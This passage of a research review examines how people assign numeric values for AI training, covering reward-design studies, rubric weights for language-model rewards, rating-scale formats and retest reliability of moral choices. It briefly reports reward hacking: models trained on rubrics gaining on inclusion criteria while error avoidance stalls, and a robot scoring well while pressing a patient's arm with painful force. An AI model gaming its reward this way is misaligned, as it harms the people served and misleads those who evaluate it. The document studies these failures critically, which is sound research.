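The recorded comments suggest a reason. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good it was to be in each state, while only 30% remarked on how rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers look fairly sensible as opinions about single moments, but they make drinking forever and never eating the best strategy. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 points on most steps. If it sets off for food nine steps away, its chance of arriving without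 getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and if it does get thirsty, it loses a point per step while it walks back to the water.

Participants who recognized the problem didn't always avoid it. Another participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water to collect it, but still gave 0.5 points for that state. This reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

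This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone collecting numeric value judgments. A person may score separate moments sincerely and consistently, and training may still produce behavior they would reject, because the algorithm maximizes the sum of those scores, which the person never considered. Asking people to score whole outcomes, such as a completed trip or a crash halfway through, avoids this mistake.

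The study also checked for overfitting, which it defined as choosing a reward that suits one learning algorithm but works poorly with others. Among the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit. One of them discarded a reward that led an agent using a standard algorithm to spend about 138,000 steps without hunger across 5,000 training runs, and submitted one that led to about 1,000.

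The 68% figure needs some caution. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if any of the participant's earlier attempts beat it by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 runs of 200 steps, that is only four steps per run. Because each reward was compared with several earlier ones under three algorithms, some participants would probably meet that threshold by chance.

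Separate simulations give stronger evidence that reward numbers that work well for one learner can work badly for another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a designer who used trial and error with one setting would learn almost nothing about which numbers would work best with another.

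Seven of the 30 "experts" were advanced undergraduates, and everyone worked on one toy problem for an hour. Participants were told the goal, so the study measured how well people turn a known goal into numbers. A designer who is unsure how bad a collision is has the additional problem of deciding that.

More encouragingly, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people with no AI expertise specified rewards about as correctly as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks were simple and involved no chance. Rani and colleagues show that in such tasks any positive reward for ending in the goal state is correct, whether it is 1 or 1,000, so people can do well without giving an accurate magnitude.

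### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

A designer who cannot say whether −10 or −1,000 is right may still be able to say which of two trips is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgments into a test called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a single trip. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function scores the same trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders match:

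coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + X)(A + D + Y))

Here A is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, D is the number that have opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This is a version of Kendall's tau, and without ties it reduces to (A − D) / (A + D).

Their example also comes from driving. A successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, but a sensible person would rather park. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

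Because the options include a gamble, the test gives some information about the size of the crash penalty. Once the crash score is lower than −90, the gamble ranks below parking and the coefficient rises to 1. It stays at 1 for every larger penalty, so these comparisons cannot distinguish −91 from −100,000. A designer who cares about one crash per million kilometers would need to include gambles with far smaller risks, which people find harder to judge.

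Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task. Participants chose between two ready-made reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% to 95% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came directly from the task's true measure of success, not from a real person's judgments, so the study could not show how well the method works when the expert is inconsistent or mistaken.

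In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. This time, one of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final weights touched down on the target in 63% of landings when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the designer had not.

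Only five people worked without the coefficient, and the reported spread of their results is what we would expect if one person's weights succeeded every time and the other four failed completely. In that case, one more such person would have doubled the group's average. The work was laborious in both conditions, and participants changed their weights about 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

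Any such check depends on whether the comparison measures what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots trained on automatically designed rewards. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the official score on one set of tabletop tasks, but at only 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. One assistive robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person ranking clips could also easily miss this, because force is hard to see on video.

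### Rubric points and blended rewards

Developers of language models set similar numbers when they combine the criteria in a rubric. They often avoid choosing weights by treating all criteria equally, which *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes as typical, but equal weights are also judgments about how much each criterion matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

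Other teams choose unequal weights by hand. For one version of its reward, *Rubrics as Rewards* converted its labels into weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. The paper warns that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. A version in which an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating did better overall.

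*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, also used trial and error. It gives each part of its rubric a fixed weight between 0 and 3. Its developers picked the weights with an ablation study, comparing results with parts of the method changed or removed. Such a study can show which weights train a better-scoring agent, but not whether one kind of safety failure is three times as bad as another.

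Blending several rewards raises the same issue. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, uses the formula

reward = α × (final answer correct) + (1 − α) × (rubric score)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α were 0.8, a correct answer that met none of the rubric's criteria would score 0.8, and a wrong answer that met all of them would score 0.2. At α = 0.5 the two would tie. The choice of α therefore decides how much good reasoning a correct answer is worth. The blending weights that the largest laboratories use for their own products are hard to find in public.

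Some developers replace part of the exchange rate with a veto. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, however well it does elsewhere. A finite penalty could not give essential criteria this absolute priority. However, an answer with one essential failure scores no better than one that fails every criterion, so the model gets no credit for fixing only some of its failures.

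Without a veto, the balance between rewards and penalties can go wrong, much as it did in the driving papers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the rubrics it analyzed put most of their weight on including things, such as facts and disclaimers, and little on avoiding errors. After training, models did much better on the inclusion criteria, but their results on the error-avoidance criteria were flat or declining. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this imbalance by having a language model raise the weights for things to avoid. The model is instructed to make the penalty for violating such an item at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more of the other criteria. This is reasoning from an indifference point, but by an AI rather than a person.

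Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with four levels of severity, from "nice-to-have" to things an answer must never do, and then shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. The adjusted weights reflect both what matters and what the model still has to learn. The method keeps the original severity weights separate, which at least preserves a record of the intended priorities.

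Yang and colleagues come closest to checking the weights for consistency. A language model compares two criteria at a time and picks the more important one. The program converts each choice into the same fixed ratio, computes the weights that fit best, and repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much. Suppose the ratio is 2. If the model picks accuracy over tone and tone over formatting, accuracy should weigh four times as much as formatting, but comparing those two directly also gives a ratio of 2, so the final weights are a compromise. The size of the gaps between weights depends largely on the ratio the researchers picked, since the model supplies only the order. There is evidence that the resulting weights are useful, since they matched the preferred answers in six benchmarks better than equal weights did.

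Most published support for rubric numbers shows that a set of weights leads to a higher benchmark score. That argument can become circular with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, because the score is determined by points that physicians assigned. It is hard to find a published study in which those physicians, or anyone else, set the points for the same rubric a second time without seeing their first answers.

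Researchers do test whether AI judges agree on which criteria an answer meets. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of two models on criteria with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and found kappas of 0.48, 0.57 and 0.53. Two judges could agree perfectly on which criteria an answer meets even if the weights were arbitrary.

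## Experiments on rating scales, comparisons and question wording

People who collect preference data have to choose a format for labelers' answers. The table shows a sample question for each of six formats.

| Format | Sample question | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | How helpful is this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? | One of a few ordered levels |
| 0–100 slider | How harmful is this answer? Drag the marker between "harmless" and "extremely harmful". | A position on a line |
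| Forced choice | Which answer is better, A or B? | An order |
| Choice with a strength label | Which answer is better, and is it slightly better, better or much better? | An order and a rough gap |
| Best-worst scaling | Which of these four answers is the most helpful, and which is the least? | The top and bottom of an order |
| Magnitude estimation | If the harm from answer A counts as 10, what number would you give the harm from answer B? | A ratio |

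The developers of Llama 2 and of Anthropic's early models had people choose between answers and label how strongly they preferred their choice. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, uses a slider from 1 to 100 for each answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistencies in the dataset. In Nvidia's HelpSteer series, HelpSteer2 contains ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct comparisons, and HelpSteer3 has comparisons with a strength score and written reasons. Magnitude estimation is the only format in which people are asked directly for a ratio, and major preference datasets that use it are hard to find.

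### The same items in different formats

Ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers can disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers, with ratings from 1 to 7, and the two disagreed for 58% of the pairs. That figure includes pairs where only one of the two methods produced a tie, so outright reversals were less common. Tied ratings are likely when people give the top score as often as these raters did.

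The format people used to judge answers also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the picks by comparison, the win rate rose above the original model's by 11.2 percentage points with the comparison-trained reward model and by 5.3 points with the ratings-trained one. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively, so training on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

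Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, separated ties from reversals. They took 720 items, each with two responses, from Anthropic's dataset. Half the items were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three computer science graduate students rated each response by itself from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose the better response or neither, and marked whether a chosen response was a little or much better. Two students labeled each item. The table shows how well they agreed. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

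| Agreement between two students | Single ratings | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, or both have none | 54% | 59% |
| No outright conflict | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa, which response is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, full numeric answer | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Neither format produced cleaner data, although comparisons are commonly assumed to. A student's ratings and choices also gave the same preference for only 60% of items, and opposite preferences for 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. That may be right, but no student repeated the same task, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the change of format and how much from ordinary inconsistency over time.

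In an experiment by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, art experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.80 for the comparisons and 0.70 for the ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produce more agreement when the number of judgments is equal. Part of the difference may come from the coarse scale, since an expert who rates 50 paintings on five levels has to give many of them the same score.

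*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer idea of why comparison can help. Professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and only choosing the better of two. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

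| Krippendorff's alpha | One at a time | Errors side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

All of these values are low, and the plain choice barely improved on separate judgments. Side-by-side marking did much more to make translators treat the same error alike in two translations. For Chinese to English, translators marked the same words in both translations 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw both. A translator who catches an error in one version but misses it in the other creates a false difference in quality, and seeing both together helps prevent this.

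*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found comparisons faster than ratings and more consistent across people, though with only eight raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev probably found no such advantage because they deliberately left "quality" undefined. If one student takes it to mean accuracy and another politeness, showing them both responses at once won't make them agree.

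The attribute being rated can affect agreement more than the rating format does. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, a larger difference than any in the translation study. Yet when raters saw a pair again, they repeated their own rating for meaning exactly in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 18 for form. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that each rater had a steady notion of when two texts mean the same thing, and that these notions differed between raters.

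*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) examines how much a strength score adds once we know which answer the labeler chose. It uses HelpSteer3, in which several labelers judge each pair of answers. A simple statistical model predicted the majority's choice first from one labeler's choice alone, then with that labeler's strength score added, and then with the written reasons added as well. The choice alone provided most of the information, and the scores and reasons each added only a little.

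This is a weak argument for discarding the scores. The prediction target is a choice, so a strength score can help only by indicating how likely other labelers are to agree. If all labelers reject dangerous medical advice in one comparison and a spelling error in another, a score that perfectly captured the difference in importance would not improve the prediction, because the majority's choice is already certain in both cases. Each labeler's own vote also counts toward the majority, which inflates how well their choice predicts it.

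The same analysis found that a labeler's written reasons predict the strength score well. They provide about 0.89 bits of information about the score, where one bit is enough to settle a 50-50 question. When the reasons are shuffled among labelers, they provide none, so labelers don't pick the strengths at random. However, a reason could predict the score just by restating it, for example with the words "slightly better", so this result doesn't show that the score measures importance.

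### Best-worst scaling and the limits of agreement

The main experiment comparing best-worst scaling with ratings is from 2017. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. For the ratings, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten workers judged each set. The formula for a term's score is

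score = share of times picked as most positive − share of times picked as most negative

If workers pick a term as most positive in 60 of its 80 appearances and as most negative in 4, its score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. The method is efficient because the two picks give the order of every pair in a set except the middle two, which is five of the six pairs.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the annotations into halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was widest for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Best-worst scaling probably saves less than 70% of the labor, because each annotation requires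 reading four terms and making two choices, while a rating requires reading only one term.

Later work mostly takes this result as given. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses 718 sets of four to score the intensity of praise in AI answers. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) reports that two pairs of people agreed more on the worst item in a set (kappas of 0.62 and 0.65) than on the best (0.56 and 0.51), probably because of the particular texts. Experiments from 2025 or 2026 that repeat the comparison with ratings are hard to find.

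Best-worst scores can be consistent across independent annotations without capturing the distances between items, because best and worst picks depend only on the order. Four AI answers that do 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of harm would get the same scores as four that do 1, 2, 3 and 400. The biodiversity paper describes its best-worst scores as an interval scale, but in this example equal differences in score correspond to very different amounts of harm. Kiritchenko and Mohammad argue that if independent annotations keep producing similar scores, we can be confident that the scores capture the true intensities, but this doesn't follow for the distances between them.

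High agreement between labelers doesn't show that the distances between their ratings measure differences in harm. Suppose every labeler uses a five-point scale on which 1 means harmless, and gives a wrong date a 3 and a dangerous drug dose a 5. They agree perfectly, but a developer who averages these numbers is assuming that one dangerous dose is as bad as two wrong dates, since the ratings are 4 and 2 points above harmless. Few of the labelers would accept that. They gave the dose a 5 because that was the highest rating available. To test the distances, the developer would have to ask a different kind of question, such as how many wrong dates would be as bad as one dangerous dose, and compare the answers with the ratings.

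### Errors in using a scale, and some remedies

People differ in which part of a scale they use. A strict labeler may rate three answers 1, 2 and 3, while a lenient one rates the same answers 3, 4 and 5. Many people also cluster their ratings at the ends of the scale. A labeler who has rated one answer 7 out of 7 can't show that the next one is better. On a 100-point scale, people tend to favor round numbers such as 50 and 75, so the scale has fewer steps in practice. Experiments that measure this in preference data are hard to find.

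A labeler's standards can also change during the work. A mediocre answer looks better after terrible ones than after excellent ones, and a tired labeler may become harsher or stop reading closely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that shifts in the labeler's state affect preference labels. Checking a dataset for such changes requires a record of when and in what order each labeler worked, but the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompts, answers and choices.

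One remedy is to anchor the points of the scale with descriptions or examples, but this doesn't guarantee consistency. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave their raters example words for both ends and the middle of a nine-point scale. When workers rated 180 of the terms twice, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first. The average change among those was 1.3 points, and changes were more common when more time passed between the two ratings.

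More detailed anchoring may work better. *TN-Eval* (2025) compares Likert ratings of therapy notes with a rubric that breaks the judgment into smaller, more objective tasks. Two annotators agreed with each other more on completeness, conciseness and faithfulness when they used the rubric. Experts rated AI-written notes as more faithful than human-written ones on the Likert scale, but the human notes scored higher with the rubric. *TN-Eval* presents this reversal as an advantage of the rubric, and it may be, but the higher agreement doesn't show which ranking is correct.

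Reference items are another remedy. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on to turn comparisons into scores from 1 to 5:

1. They fitted the comparisons to give each painting a quality value q, in arbitrary units.
2. They chose the reference paintings and pulled their q values toward levels that matched their average ratings.
3. They fitted a curve, score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)), choosing a and b so that the reference paintings came out close to their ratings.

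Two formulas for step 1 gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with the reference paintings and 0.28 without them. The reference paintings make the scores more stable, but the distances still come from the experts' ratings. If the experts treat the difference between 4 and 5 as larger than the difference between 1 and 2, the final scores have the same distortion.

A third remedy is to standardize each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The strict labeler's 1, 2 and 3 and the lenient labeler's 3, 4 and 5 both become −1, 0 and 1. Standardizing can do harm if one labeler receives worse answers than another, because it erases that difference in quality. Song and colleagues standardized their translators' error scores, and reduced this risk by having the same three translators judge every translation of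 a document. They didn't test whether standardizing helped.

A more serious drawback is that standardization can erase the value magnitudes a developer wants to measure. Suppose one labeler thinks three answers are almost equally good and rates them 50, 51 and 52 on a slider, while another thinks they differ enormously and rates them 0, 50 and 100. After standardization, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1. If the labelers meant their original ratings, the developer has lost the information about how far apart each of them thought the answers were.

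### Sliders for robot trajectories

A model can instead estimate how each person uses the scale. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink and let them move a slider toward the one they preferred. The method assumes that, apart from random error,

slider position = (value of A − value of B) / (s × largest possible gap)

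where 1 is the end of the slider nearest A, −1 is the end nearest B, and any result beyond those limits stays at the end. The number s, between 0 and 1, describes how soon a person runs out of slider. Suppose the largest possible gap is 10 points and A is 4 points better than B. Someone with s = 1 moves the slider to 0.4, and someone with s = 0.5 moves it to 0.8, although they value the trajectories identically. The algorithm estimates s along with the person's values, so it doesn't have to treat the second person as caring twice as much.

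Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between A, B and "about equal" in two experiments, with 18 and 14 participants. After ten questions of each kind, the rewards learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better. This test favored the slider somewhat, because the later answers were also slider positions. Participants were about equally satisfied with either method when they watched the trajectory it selected as best for them. They found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

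The answers were also noisy. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the error at 0.35 after pilot trials, so someone whose true position was 0.4 could easily answer 0.05 or 0.75. They acknowledge that such a large error may mean their model of how people use sliders is inaccurate. The evidence suggests that sliders convey more information than plain choices, but it would be unwise to treat a single slider position as a measurement of the gap in value between two options.

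### Training labelers and rewording the question

Labelers can also answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. For example, a delivery vehicle in a game might lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip, the vehicle collects a coin but ends up farther from the destination. In another, it collects nothing but gets closer. The first clip has the higher score so far, but the second shows better decisions. Most algorithms that learn from such clips assume people compare the total reward in each clip. An alternative assumes they compare regret, which is how much a clip's decisions lose relative to the best possible ones.

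In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught people the rewards in a game like this and tested three ways of getting their choices to follow a particular rule. They displayed each clip's sum of rewards or its regret, trained people to work out that value themselves, or only reworded the question. The rewording changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the sum, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

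| Intervention | People per group | Sum rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train people on the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but the developer must already know the reward to do it, so the result shows only that people can be influenced. Training is practical and worked nearly as well in the original game. In the new game, training on regret had no effect, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. Rewording is the easiest intervention, but it helped only with the sum rule. The groups were very small, except those shown the quantity. Ten people made about 500 choices, and the significance tests treat each choice as an independent observation,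 so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

More conformity didn't always produce a better reward. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from the control group's. But in the original game, the reward learned from people trained on the sum rule did poorly, even though their choices matched the rule much better.

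Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible for their game, where everyone had just learned the same rewards, but less clear for labelers who bring their own values. The researchers asked people trained on the sum rule which path had the highest "score so far", an arithmetic question, rather than which path they preferred. Afterwards, these participants rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, and averaged 4.2 out of 7. People trained on the regret rule averaged 6.3. Training on the sum rule apparently led people to give many labels they didn't endorse.

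This can be acceptable if the algorithm really needs the sum and the developer asks for it openly. The danger is greater when labelers have no settled view, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is common for questions about values. If a developer trains such labelers to treat a factual error as worse than a rude remark, their labels may become very consistent but will reflect the developer's weighting.

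Instructions can have the same ambiguous effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 90% of labelers' written justifications mention factors close to the dataset's attributes, such as correctness, and only 6% mention style. The paper attributes this to instructing labelers to focus on substance. Those instructions may have changed what labelers valued in an answer, or only which reasons they thought they should write down.

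A new wording can also change people's choices in an unexpected way. In a version of the game with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in a clip and where it left the vehicle. Choices shifted significantly toward the regret rule instead. The researchers could detect this because they knew the true rewards. A developer who doesn't know them could train one model on labels from trained labelers and another on labels from untrained ones, then ask people who had no part in the labeling which model's behavior they prefer.

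## Asking the same person twice: retests of choices and ratings

People who build AI datasets rarely ask an annotator the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half were about machine translation, where researchers still measure this. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), for example, reports the average gap between two scores by the same annotator on a 100-point scale. Fifteen of the 56 give too little information to work out how much time passed between the two answers. Most of the others repeated the question within one session, when annotators might remember their first answer. Medical researchers often report self-agreement, and economists have retested the values people place on health and the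 environment.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 online workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers chose the same label 74% of the time. The lowest rate for any task was 69%, for judging whether a text is positive, negative or objective. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so typical texts would probably give higher rates. But each task had only two or three possible labels, so workers would often repeat a label by chance. If someone uses two labels equally often, 74% agreement is a kappa of only 0.48.

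Retests of preferences between chatbot answers are even harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one in which people compared an answer that used stored information about them with one that didn't. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). In some of the other 24, they may have changed only to "about the same". People preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%) if they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) if they had called it slightly better. We would expect this difference if strength labels reflect the size of a preference. But with so few comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

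### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most thorough retests come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients' positions to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

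A person's stability on a pair of patients is the share of times they made their more frequent choice. Someone who chooses patient A 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80%. The minimum is 50%, but a person who decided by coin flip all 20 times would average about 59%, because one patient would usually come up more often by chance.

| Repeated pair | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
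|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Repeating the second controversial pair showed that the group's almost even split mainly reflected disagreement between people rather than guessing. One patient would gain 10 years of life, had a dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Stability was 86%, whereas guessing would give about 59%, so most people had a view.

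Someone with 86% stability picks their usual patient 86% of the time, so their answers on two randomly chosen occasions will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is close to the 74% for language annotation. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

The smaller study had 19 participants, used simpler patient descriptions, and showed each pair once per session. Stability was again about 99% on the uncontroversial pairs. It was 90%, 94% and 95% on the three pairs the researchers had expected to be controversial, but only the pair with 90% stability really divided the participants.

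Boerstler and colleagues looked for the cause of the changes. People didn't seem to be rushing, since on the controversial pairs they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in the evenly split case). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. The patients in the first uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet people were 99% stable on it. The best predictor of stability was how similarly a person valued the two patients. The researchers estimated each person's weights for the five features and used them to score both patients. On the controversial pairs, the gap between the scores correlated with stability at 0.43.

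The choices near a person's indifference point are the most informative for measuring value magnitudes, but they are also the least repeatable. This pattern fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions. They analyzed the 404 people who completed at least three. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Answers were again less stable when the two options were closer in value. This test was cleaner than the earlier one because the researchers estimated each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated.

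Both studies probably understate how inconsistent the general public would be. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study, 1,006 failed an attention check or completed too few sessions, and those who remained may have been more careful than average. The participants were also laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, and doctors may or may not be more consistent.

### Changed answers and changed rules

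A person can change her answer without changing how she weighs things. Suppose she gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and five points for each dependent. If A would gain ten more years than B, but B has two more dependents, the patients tie, and she might pick A on Monday and B on Thursday using the same rule. If she decides on Friday that a dependent is worth ten points, her rule has changed, and she will now pick B every time. A retest that included only easy pairs could miss this change, because the same patient might score higher under both rules.

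Keswani and colleagues therefore measure the stability of the rule separately:

1. Fit a statistical model to a person's 60 answers from one session.
2. Fit another model to her 60 answers from a different session.
3. Use both models to predict her choice for each of 10,000 random pairs of patients.
4. Calculate how often the predictions agree, corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

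Because 60 answers are not many, the two models will differ somewhat even if the person's rule stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating people who follow a fixed list of priorities, starting with the longest wait and then the most dependents. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs. For real people the figure was 79.6%, and for models of two different people it was 73.4%.

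Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 88.6% as evidence that people change their rule between sessions, but this evidence is weak because the simulated people never make mistakes. A real person with constant weights who wavers on close choices would also produce models that agree less often. A fairer baseline would simulate people with constant weights who waver as much as the participants did.

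The time between sessions gives better evidence that people's rules change. If people only wavered at random, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions a day apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between session models fell as the interval grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Forgetting earlier answers can't explain this trend, since 48 of the 60 pairs were not repeats. Some people's rules probably drifted, though the correlation is small.

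Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each measure. Most were either stable in both answers and rule (147 people) or unstable in both (153). Another 49 had stable answers but a less stable rule, and 55 had the reverse. People with stable answers tended to simplify over time, relying more on the feature they already cared about most. Those unstable in both kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one. The study reports a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the amount of change in this group, but the measure adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can only increase.

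These differences affect how well a model can predict people's choices. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Part of each gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. But for the least stable group, errors also became more common as more time passed after training. This pattern was clear in three of four tests, and random wavering alone would not cause it.

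Consistent answers also did not mean that people knew how much each feature influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave importance scores that were further from their fitted weights than other people's were. They relied on a few features but reported that more mattered. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead.

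### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

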